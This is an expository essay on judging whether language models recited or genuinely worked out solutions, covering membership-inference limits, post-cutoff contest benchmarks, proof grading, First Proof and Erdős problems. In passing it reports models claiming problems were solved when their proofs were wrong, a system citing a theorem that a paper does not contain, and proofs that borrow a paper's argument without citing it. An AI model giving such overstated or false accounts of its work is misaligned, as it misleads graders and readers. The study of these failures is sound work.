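Better scores wouldn't necessarily remove the main difficulty, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a judge that a model trained on a text, someone must show that the result would be very unlikely if it hadn't. They need to know the test's false-positive rate for that text:

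false-positive rate = probability of a positive result on x for models trained without x

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model without x, so they have to estimate the rate another way. Zhang, Das and colleagues find a fault in each of the three proposed methods.

Some researchers estimate the test's false-positive rate by running it on texts too recent for the model to have seen. One problem is that these texts differ in date from the text being tested, x. Another is that this measures how one model behaves on other texts instead of how other models, trained without x, behave on x. If half of those models would give x a low loss by chance, while every other unseen text has a high loss, this method would suggest a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate for x is 50%.

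Others take members from just before the training cutoff and non-members from just after it. This reduces the difference in dates, but it works only for texts published near the cutoff. Some of the presumed members may not be in the training data, because different sources can have different cutoffs.

The third method compares a published text with versions that its author never released, such as drafts. This comparison can mislead because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had not trained on any of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability in their text than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him. A successful explanation spreads in the same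 way. If teachers have copied a textbook's account of ice into thousands of worksheets, a model could assign the textbook's words a high probability without having trained on the book.

They allow three exceptions:

- **Random strings.** A publisher can pick a string at random, hide it in a web page and later rank all the possible strings by how probable the model finds them. If the model never saw the page, the real string is equally likely to have any rank. With 10,000 possible strings, the chance that it ranks in the top 100 is at most 1%.
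- **Watermarks.** An author can use a secret key to favour certain words slightly throughout a text, then check whether the model's output favours them too.
- **Long verbatim passages.** If a short prompt makes a model produce a long and unpredictable passage word for word, coincidence is very unlikely, because so many other continuations were possible. (As the deletion experiments showed, the model may have learned the passage from near-copies.)

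None of these helps much with an ordinary explanation of ice. Random strings and watermarks have to be in the text before the developer collects it, and a model could produce a sentence as short and natural as A by coincidence. The paper also accepts membership tests in experiments where researchers control the training, and as a first filter before a more reliable check, which is how the GPT-2 study used them.

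Their argument sets the standard of proof a court might want. Someone who only wants rough odds could borrow an error rate from similar open models, and the agreement between OLMo 2 and other open models partly supports this. But nobody outside the company that made a closed model could check whether the rate holds for it, and even a known error rate isn't enough to work out how likely it is that the model trained on the text.

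That also depends on the base rate, the share of texts like this one that are in the training data. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half of all the texts were members, and 713 of the 1,000 with the highest scores were members too. A top score was therefore 713/287, or about 2.5, times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For a base rate b, the probability that a text with such a score is a member is

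P(member | top score) = 713b / (713b + 287(1 − b))

About 15% of the documents that Olmo 3's developers started with passed their filters, which gives a rough base rate for web pages. With b = 0.15, the formula gives 107 / (107 + 244) = 0.30. So even if a page gets one of the highest scores on a test that uses an unusual amount of compute, it is still more likely than not that the model never trained on it.

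| Base rate | Probability of membership after a top score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 96% |

A well-written page about ice is probably more likely than a random page to pass the filters. The training data almost certainly contain at least one explanation of why ice floats, so we would learn almost nothing from using a membership test to check whether they do.

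## Problems published after the training cutoff

Text searches and membership tests start from a passage that might have been in the training data. Another approach uses problems that first appeared after the model's training cutoff. These problems are holdouts, meaning that their solutions weren't available in training, so the model can't have memorised them. This approach doesn't require searching the training data, so it also works on closed models.

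It depends on three assumptions:

- The cutoff is known and covers every stage of training, including post-training.
- The problem is new in substance and not just in wording.
- The model didn't look up the solution while answering.

Nearly all the evidence comes from programming and mathematics contests, which regularly publish new problems. No contest includes questions such as why ice floats, and that explanation can't serve as a holdout because it was published long before any model's training cutoff. A written proof is the closest thing to an explanation that these contests grade.

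### How dated benchmarks work

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 programming problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024, and labels each with its contest date. A fair test uses only the problems published after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't given a cutoff. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass all of the problem's tests.

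*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mathematics by giving models the problems of a new contest within hours or days of its end. Each model answers every problem four times, and the public results flag any model released after the contest, since it could have trained on the problems.

Most of the contests in both collections check only whether a program works or a number is right. Scoring answers for correctness avoids WikiMIA's problem, which is that old and new texts differ in vocabulary, but it reveals little about the quality of an explanation.

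### Contests that grade the whole proof

A problem from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), reprinted in Evan Chen's *USAMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), shows how different an answer and an explanation can be. In the problem, a positive whole number is solitary if every pair of non-negative whole numbers that adds up to it includes at least one number containing the digit 1. Contestants must find, with proof, how many solitary numbers are below 10²⁰²⁶.

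There is one solitary number below 10 (1), three below 100 (1, 19 and 21) and seven below 1,000. Each count is one less than a power of 2, which suggests that the answer is 2²⁰²⁶ − 1. That guess is correct and would earn full marks in a contest that asks only for the answer. A proof has to show why the pattern continues. Putting a 2 in the hundreds place of 1, 19 and 21 gives 201, 219 and 221, and the only other new solitary number below 1,000 is 199, so the count rises from 3 to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Most of the work is proving that the same thing happens with every further digit.

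Early models were much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave models the six problems of USAMO 2025, starting within hours of their release. Four experts with olympiad experience marked the proofs out of 7, with two experts marking each problem. Seven of the eleven models eventually tested scored below 5%. One of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 2%, although Balunovic and colleagues report that it got 86.7% of the answers right on that year's AIME, the contest that the lottery problem came from. The USAMO is harder, which accounts for part of the gap. But the models also found patterns in small cases and asserted that they always hold, a mistake that is easy to make with the solitary numbers. Their responses almost always stated that the problem was solved.

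Proof scores have since risen to the maximum. The table gives some of the best results, including those in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project.

| Contest | Proof scores | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 25% | MathArena's experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), July 2025 | GPT-5 (released in August) 38%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 32% | MathArena's experts |
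| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 86% | The official jury |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 98%, GPT-5.4 95% | Language models, with manual review |
| IMO, July 2026 | dots-note-3.0 100% | The IMO's organisers |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, much better than the table suggests. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the perfect score in 2026 came from a model built by the Chinese social-media company RedNote. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that Huawei's model also got full marks, but only seven of the 666 human contestants did. An investor gave the problems to four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored 42 points.

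Release dates affect how strong these scores are as evidence. DeepSeek released the May version of R1 about two months after USAMO 2025, so published solutions might have contributed to its 30% score. The two MathArena papers differ on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before or after the problems, but the gap was only a few days, far too short to train on them. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, the month after that year's USAMO, so we can't tell from the release date whether the model trained on published solutions.

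The 2026 IMO is a better test in this respect. According to InternetUA, the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and they had to submit the models' solutions by a deadline. Human help was forbidden. The schedule left very little time to train a model on published solutions.

A correct proof is not always a good explanation, and marks for correctness don't measure how clear a proof is. The judges of USAMO 2026 found GPT-5.4's proofs clearer and better organised than those of other models, while some open-weight models wrote proofs that were too short or hard to follow.

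### Measuring a drop at the cutoff

If a model benefited from training on older problems, its score should fall on problems published after its training cutoff. The score could also fall because the later problems are harder. Comparing the model with one that has an earlier cutoff helps separate the two explanations.

Suppose that model P trained on text up to the end of June, and model Q on text up to the end of the previous December. Here are some invented scores for two sets of problems:

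| Model | January to June problems | July to December problems | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Q | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

All of the problems are new to Q, so its fall of 10 points suggests that the later ones are harder. P fell by 25 points, and the difference is an estimate of how much P gained from having seen the earlier problems:

estimated gain = (70 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 15 points

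With 100 problems in each half of the year, each of the four scores has a standard error of about 5 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 points, so chance could easily produce a gain of 15. With 400 problems in each half, the standard error of the estimate would be about 5 points, and chance would be unlikely to produce a gain that large.

The calculation also assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, but they might instead lower them by the same proportion. Q lost a fifth of its score. The same proportional loss would have lowered P's score to 56%, leaving 11 points of its fall unexplained instead of 15.

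Jain and colleagues found drops like this in real models. A DeepSeek base model's score fell from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September, the month DeepSeek released the model. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated cutoff. Codestral, a coding model, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Each month has only about twenty LeetCode problems, so the monthly figures are rough. But the models' scores fell in different months, which suggests that harder problems didn't cause the drops. GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff came before all of the problems, showed no drastic change over this period.

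The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. LeetCode problems may have been more common in the training data. A steady score doesn't prove that a model never saw the older problems. The Claude 3 models had a cutoff of August 2023 and showed no sharp drop after it, which could mean that they hadn't trained on the older problems or that training on them hadn't helped.

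Human contestants can take the place of the second model. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which was already online when developers trained many of the models, with their scores on AIME 2025, using human results to correct for the difference in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than this correction predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

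Training on the problems is the most likely cause, but developers may also have used AIME 2024 scores to choose between versions of a model, which would inflate those scores without any copying.

Unlike a search for matching text, a drop in scores can reveal that a model reused solutions even if it changed every word or learned them in another language. But the drop measures reuse only across a whole set of problems. P solved 70 of every 100 problems published before its cutoff. Perhaps 15 of those successes depended on having seen the problems, but the scores don't show which ones.

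### Stated and effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that a single cutoff date can be misleading. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured a model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity rises and falls with the average loss. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

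A model trained on the RedPajama corpus had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though the corpus includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the corpus's Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Recent crawls of the web contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, and deduplication misses copies with small differences.

Most of these effective cutoffs are earlier than the stated ones, which makes a drop in scores harder to interpret. A model may have seen very little text from the year before its stated cutoff, so its scores could start to fall long before that date. The earlier cutoffs don't invalidate a holdout of problems published after the stated date, because they aren't evidence that later text got into the training data.

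Holdout problems should be newer than all of the model's training text, including text the model saw only a little of. The cutoff date for web pages can be too early, since other training text may be newer, as some of Olmo 3's synthetic text was. Post-training can also add newer problems with worked solutions. For a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the date the developer reports.

The release date is therefore a safer limit than the stated cutoff. Weights downloaded before a contest can't have been trained on its problems. But a company can change the weights of a model it runs on its own servers and keep the same name. Balunovic and colleagues consider this risk small for MathArena, because they test models within days of a contest and incorporating new data through training currently takes much longer.

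### Older copies of new problems

Contest organisers try to choose original problems, but they can't check everything posted online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an assistant that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of problems from the 2025 AIME and HMMT contests. They report finding similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

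Problems published after the training cutoff vary in how closely they resemble earlier ones. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Judging by its title, a Quora question asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which is the same problem with the notation already converted to algebra. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. With b greater than 9, this leaves b = 21 and b = 49, whose sum is 70. A model that had learned a solution to the Quora question would have needed only to sum the two bases.

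Another AIME problem concerns a trapezoid with equal slanted sides, an area of 72, and a circle of radius 3 that touches all four sides. A question on the tutoring site Wyzant describes the same kind of figure with a radius of 10 and an area of 510. In both, doubling the radius gives the height, and dividing the area by the height gives the average of the two parallel sides, which is also the length of each slanted side. The contest problem also requires the sum of the squares of the parallel sides, which takes a further step. The overlap is closer to applying the same argument to different numbers than to rewording the same explanation.

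The links don't show when the Quora and Wyzant questions were posted, and a question posted after the contest would not count as an earlier copy. The other six AIME matches are on Mathematics Stack Exchange, which numbers its questions in order, and their numbers show that all six were posted before 2025.

Balunovic and colleagues say that the matches are mostly for easier problems and don't affect the overall results. That seems reasonable for ranking models, but more than a quarter of this supposedly new exam is doubtful as evidence that a model worked out a particular solution.

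### Looking up the solution

Publishing a problem after the training cutoff keeps it out of the training data, but a model that can search the web can still find a solution posted an hour ago. Solutions to famous contests appear very quickly. Petrov and colleagues prepared their marking schemes for USAMO 2025 with the help of solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums, and they tested the first models within hours of the problems' release. A model with web access could have read the same forums.

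The simplest precaution is to turn web search off. *Beyond Benchmarks* does this for its research questions because they come from recent public papers, and a model with search could find the paper that contains the answer. However, people often use models with search turned on, so a test without it is less like ordinary use.

InternetUA's coverage of the 2026 IMO mentions the ban on human help but no rule about web search. If a model could search the web, a record of its searches would show whether it had opened a page with a solution, but its score would not, because proofs reworded from a forum could earn the same 42 points as proofs the model had worked out itself.

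### What a correct proof rules out

If all three assumptions hold, a model that proves a new theorem in a contest can't have copied, paraphrased or translated anyone's solution to that problem, including the official one. New wording alone wouldn't rule out a paraphrase or translation. Because the graders check each step, the model must also have produced a complete argument, not just a fluent one.

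The model may still have adapted a solution to an older problem. The problem of the solitary numbers, for example, can be solved with a common technique for problems about digits, which is to go through the digits from right to left and keep track of when the addition carries a 1. A model could have learned this technique from hundreds of worked solutions. It would still have to recognise that the technique applies and work out which digits prevent a sum without any 1s, and both steps are specific to this problem.

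Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives some support to the view that models succeed by recombining familiar material. Its author thought in March 2025 that models like o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for many USAMO problems, and that minor improvements could be enough for them to solve these problems. Human contestants prepare similarly, by studying past problems until they know the standard techniques, and few people would say that a student who then solves a new problem is merely reciting.

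How much of a proof the model constructed itself depends on how closely the problem resembles an older one. For the AIME question about bases, a nearly complete solution may have already been online. For the hardest problem on an IMO, the closest precedent might supply only one of several ideas. With an open-data model, someone could search the training data for that precedent and compare its solution with the model's step by step. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 proofs that scored 95% and 98%.

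## Problems with no published solution

Contest organisers set problems that a well-prepared person can solve in a few hours, so a close precedent often exists. Mathematicians can supply two harder kinds of holdout: problems whose solutions they haven't yet published, and open problems, which have no known solution. A model can't have learned a solution to either from its training data, unless an unpublished solution leaked or a supposedly open problem had already been solved. The evidence is again about proofs.

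### Testing models on private solutions

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems whose solutions are still private. For its first trial, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. They uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and released readable versions about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try any AI system on the questions. Nobody formally graded the results. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work people had done.

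The questions weren't perfectly secret either, because the organisers had tried them on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on chats, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. The organisers collected ten problems from mathematicians in different fields, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. In April they had tested the candidate problems on several leading models through a service that kept no data. The models solved none of the ten, and the organisers dropped two other candidates because published results turned out to settle them almost immediately.

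They ran four systems on the problems between 28 May and 1 June, giving each system 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft, check and revise a proof. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University supplied one called ProofCouncil, and teams from UCLA and Princeton supplied the other two. About 30 expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

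ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness five each, and the Princeton harness one. Between them they solved seven. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who wasn't sure the other three were harder but thought they tended to be further from anything in the literature. We would expect this if the systems mostly adapt published arguments, but three problems are too few to show that they do.

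A third batch followed in October, with human proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, including a new version of ProofCouncil built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In its results announcement, First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra on its own seven, an academic harness called MerLean four, and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

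| | First trial | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Length of human proofs | About 5 pages or less | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| Systems | Anyone's choice | 4 | 5 |
| Formal grading | None | About 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Solved by the best system | – | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | – | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

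The last two columns are not strictly comparable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the problems changed, and that under the new scoring a wrong proof could get a negative score while a blank answer got zero.

### Problem 2: a new problem with an old proof

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics". Such problems can still be close to published work, as Problem 2 of the second batch is.

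The problem comes from a question about Möbius bands, which you make by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. If the strip is 1 unit wide and λ units long, how small can λ be? Schwartz (2025), in *The optimal paper Moebius band*, proved that λ must be greater than √3, which settled a conjecture from 1977. *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band* (Schwartz, 2024) is an earlier and simpler account, and its central calculation needs little more than school geometry.

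Every paper Möbius band contains straight line segments that run across it from edge to edge. Schwartz calls them "bends" and proves that some pair of them forms a "T-pattern", meaning that they lie in the same plane at right angles, like the bar and stem of a T that don't quite touch. The band has only one edge, a loop of length 2λ, which the four ends of the bar and stem divide into four arcs. Two arcs, with total length S, join the ends of the bar to the top of the stem. The other two, with total length L, join the ends of the bar to the foot of the stem.

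Let t be the distance along the strip between the two ends of the bar. The strip is 1 unit wide, so the bar has length √(1 + t²) by Pythagoras, and the stem has length at least 1. The proof then combines three facts:

- S is at least √(1 + t²), because the two arcs make a path from one end of the bar to the other.
- L is greater than √(5 + t²), because that path has to go down to the foot of the stem, more than 1 unit below the bar, and back up.
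- S = L − 2t, which one can see by cutting the band along the stem and laying it flat.

The first two facts show that the length of the loop, S + L, is greater than √(1 + t²) + √(5 + t²). The last two show that it is also greater than 2√(5 + t²) − 2t. For positive t, the first bound rises as t increases, while the second falls. They meet at t = 1/√3, where both equal 2√3. The loop is therefore longer than 2√3, so λ is greater than √3.

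For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a strip made of triangles, each with one side on the strip's edge and two sides running across. Each triangle must change shape so that the side on the edge gets shorter and the other two get longer. The problem is to prove that √3 is still the limit. The published theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes a material that bends without stretching, but its proof can be adapted. The bar and stem only get longer and the edge only gets shorter, so the lower limits on S and L still hold if one measures S and L on the flat strip. A solver must still prove that a T-pattern exists and construct bands with λ just above √3.

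Schwartz chose the problem partly to see whether a system would make this connection. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could probably solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know the proof might need years.

Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, using the terms "bends" and "T-patterns" and the paper's labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two much older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. ChatGPT cited the paper only as background for a different part of its proof. The Princeton harness applied Schwartz's theorem directly to the stretching triangles, where it isn't valid, and the referees rejected its proof.

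A shared strategy alone wouldn't have shown that the systems used the paper. On Problem 6, ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy as an unpublished human proof, perhaps because there are few good ways to solve the problem. The labels are much stronger evidence, because the geometry doesn't require those four letters. They may also help to identify the source. Schwartz's simpler account from 2024 labels the two segments X and Y and the arcs L and S, so the systems' labels point to the research paper or a copy of it.

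This borrowing is most like sentence C in the ice example, which applies A's argument to silicon, though with some of A's wording left in. The Princeton harness's failure shows that the adaptation took some mathematical skill. In the second half of its proof, ProofCouncil surprised the referees by constructing a suitable band from six triangles. A single proof can therefore contain both a closely copied argument and an apparently new one.

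### Did the systems remember the paper or look it up?

Schwartz's paper appeared in January 2025, so models released in 2026 could easily have trained on it. The systems could also have found it during the test, because First Proof's set-up allowed them to fetch material such as PDFs of papers. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) publish their harness's instructions in *ProofCouncil*. They told its main model to search the web for papers and citations, and the model could also ask a helper program to download papers in full.

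The cost records for ChatGPT show about 100,000 tokens of input, but its prompt and the text of Problem 2 together come to perhaps a thousand. The extra input may have been web pages, although it could also have been the model's own earlier work, which some tools feed back to a model at each step.

Abouzaid and colleagues don't say whether any system opened Schwartz's paper, but they published the systems' logs. If a log shows that a system downloaded the paper before it first used the term "T-pattern", the borrowing probably came from retrieval at answer time. Rerunning the same models without web access would be a better test. If they still produced the labels B, T, D and H, they must have learned them in training.

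The third batch didn't settle this either, because GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean all had web search on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). That paper's own system worked offline on both batches, but a language model graded its answers by comparing the final statements with the published ones, and nobody refereed the proofs.

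Citations are a poor guide to which sources a system used. In the third batch, the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, so a missing citation doesn't mean that a system worked without a source. Citations can also be false. On Problem 4 of the second batch, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

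### Problem 5: a proof unlike the human one

Problem 5 is about an equation that can be thought of as describing the temperature along a rod. Random noise constantly disturbs the temperature, which also gets an extra push wherever it is exactly zero. The problem is to decide whether the rod can have more than one long-run pattern of fluctuations. It can't, but this is hard to prove because the push is too abrupt for the standard methods. The three mathematicians who set the problem took four to five weeks to solve it.

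The human proof relies on showing that the effects of the starting temperature fade in the long run. ProofCouncil compared the rod with a simpler one that has noise but no push. It showed that, after any amount of time, any outcome with zero probability for the simpler rod also has zero probability for the real one. A classical argument then implies that there is only one long-run pattern. This comparison is a somewhat stronger result than the one in the human proof. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and considered it novel.

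A leak of the human solution couldn't explain this proof, because the two are too different. Some other paper might contain the same argument, but three specialists who read the proof closely considered it new. ChatGPT, ProofCouncil's main underlying model, failed on this problem when given a single prompt. That would be surprising if the model had memorised a complete solution, although a model can't always reproduce what it has memorised.

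ProofCouncil's main estimate depends on the stochastic sewing lemma, an already published technique for controlling very irregular terms. The human proof also uses the lemma, but in a different way. ProofCouncil's use of the lemma is like having the three facts from the ice example in D and working out how they connect.

Problem 9 provides weaker evidence of the same kind. The task was to interpret certain numbers as counts of objects. Three systems found correct interpretations, all different from each other and from the human one, so they are unlikely to have copied a single source. Agreement between systems is harder to judge, because two systems may give similar proofs out of similar habits, even if neither copied. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI-written proofs resemble each other in their citations nearly twice as much as they resemble human proofs.

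### Open problems that somebody had already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős and records which ones are solved. In early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, of which 483 were marked as solved. "Open" on the site roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

This caused confusion in October 2025, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems on the open list of Bloom's site that were already solved. GPT-5 had found existing papers, which was useful to the site but involved no new mathematics. The count of problems GPT-5 had moved from "open" to "solved" would have been the same if GPT-5 had proved all ten itself.

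In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. An automatic checker kept 212 of its answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only for an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial. The remaining 13 solved the problem Erdős meant.

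Aletheia identified a solution in the literature for five of the 13 problems. For another four, it produced a correct solution that the researchers later found had already been published. The remaining four solutions appear to be new, though two of them solve only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues don't think any of the four would be enough for a research paper on its own, and they compare some of them to student exercises.

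Finding earlier solutions was the longest and hardest part of the project. The team's specialists examined the promising answers first, and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. The team then circulated the solutions privately among more experts before publishing them, and updated the paper when readers found further precedents. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four because of what people found in the literature, not because of mistakes in the proofs.

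### "Subconscious plagiarism"

A model can reproduce knowledge from its training data without crediting the source. This is a particular concern for the four Aletheia solutions that turned out to be in the literature already. Feng and colleagues read the records of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't taken these solutions directly from the published ones. But such a record can show only that a system opened or mentioned a paper. A model can write out an argument it learned in training without any sign of where it came from. The researchers therefore describe the four solutions as apparently independent and accept that they could have come from training, perhaps through intermediate sources.

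Aletheia, for example, found a simple counterexample to Erdős's conjecture in Problem 397. Later, GPT-5.2 Pro combined with Harmonic's system Aristotle found the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 test for choosing China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Old olympiad problems are widely available online with solutions, so both systems may well have trained on this one. A search for "Erdős problem 397" wouldn't have found the test problem, because the test didn't present it as an Erdős problem.

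By 5 February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted ten Erdős problems on which language models had produced new results by themselves, with eight full solutions and two partial ones. Four of the eight, all by GPT-5.2 Pro, were similar to earlier human arguments. The researchers also list four problems for which people announced AI-assisted solutions as new before somebody found a solution in the literature. One of these, Problem 281, still counts among the eight because the AI's proof differed from the published one. By then, Tao had created a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems.

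Later tests use problems that are less likely to have an overlooked solution. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty. Systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance, so failures count as well as successes. They acknowledge, however, that a controlled test doesn't show how much of a solution was already in the literature.

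OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026 is harder to check for borrowed ideas. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it covers 372 of about 4,000 open problems that the company had given an unreleased model, and that about 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. Only ten results come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, an outsider can't see whether the model started from somebody else's idea. Lean doesn't help, because it accepts a correct proof whether or not it was copied.

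### An earlier proof that the model couldn't have read

An earlier solution matters for recitation only if the model could have learned from it. Schmitt and colleagues describe a case where this is doubtful, Erdős Problem 539. The problem starts with a set of n positive whole numbers. Each number is divided by the greatest common divisor it shares with each number in the set, including itself. The set containing 4 and 6, for example, gives three different results, 1, 2 and 3. The problem is to find how few different results a set of n numbers can give.

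Mathematicians had published a proof that the smallest count grows at least as fast as n^(1/2) and no faster than n^(2/3). ProofCouncil constructed sets that lower the upper limit to n^(1/2), apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. Without such factors, the upper limit for a million numbers falls from about 10,000 to about 1,000.

Schmitt and colleagues then discovered that Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had announced an improvement on the n^(2/3) limit years earlier. The evidence is in the abstracts of two seminar talks that Leader gave in 2009 and 2012. Schmitt and colleagues know of no written proof and don't know what the new limit was, so they don't claim to have been first. The abstracts include only the claim that an improvement is possible, so ProofCouncil could have learned from them that the old limit could be beaten, but not how. Unless a written proof exists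 somewhere, ProofCouncil must have got its argument in some other way.

### What experts notice and a text search misses

An expert can recognise familiar mathematics that a text search can miss because it is presented differently. On Problem 3 of the second batch, which concerns probabilities of weighted sums, ProofCouncil based its proof on a rule about colourings. The referees saw that, after trivial rescaling, the rule was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known problem almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil didn't make this connection, and so missed a published result that would have given it much more of the answer. This is weak evidence that it worked out the rule itself, since a proof taken from the literature on the conjecture would probably have mentioned the conjecture by name.

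Experts also know of results that are special cases of more general ones, or that appear in unexpected places. A remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised this. A counterexample to Problem 707 appeared in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem, so no search for the problem's name would have found it. Paraphrase search might find some of these passages, but it would have to match an example in one paper to the question it answers in another.

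Sometimes the expert is the person whose work a system has used. One of the referees for Problem 2, whose identity Abouzaid and colleagues say can be deduced, noted that the UCLA harness had cited other papers on the subject and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not". Few people could have recognised the labels from the referee's paper so quickly. This is also a weakness of the method, because the result depends on who reads the proof, and an expert in one area may miss a precedent in another.

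### When finding no precedent is good evidence

An early search for precedents can be unreliable. In the Gemini study, nine of Aletheia's solutions appeared to be new after professional mathematicians had looked for precedents, but further checking showed that five were not.

A failed search for an earlier solution is stronger evidence that none exists when many people have had a reason to solve the problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been famous for 80 years. If somebody had published a disproof in that time, specialists would almost certainly have known about it. Obscure problems don't attract that much attention, and Feng and colleagues think this is why so many AI solutions to Erdős problems turn out to have precedents. The solutions are often so simple that nobody would have taken much notice if a person had found them.

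Asking the people who work on a problem also helps. Besides its First Proof entry, the ProofCouncil team collected 30 open problems from researchers, who had probably already looked for solutions in their own field. The researchers reviewed 21 outputs and judged five to be complete solutions. A team member had submitted one of the problems, so the team sent the solution to that problem to three outside experts, who considered the results new. This is better evidence of novelty than a problem's "open" label on a public website, but the team hasn't released the solutions, so other mathematicians can't look for precedents.

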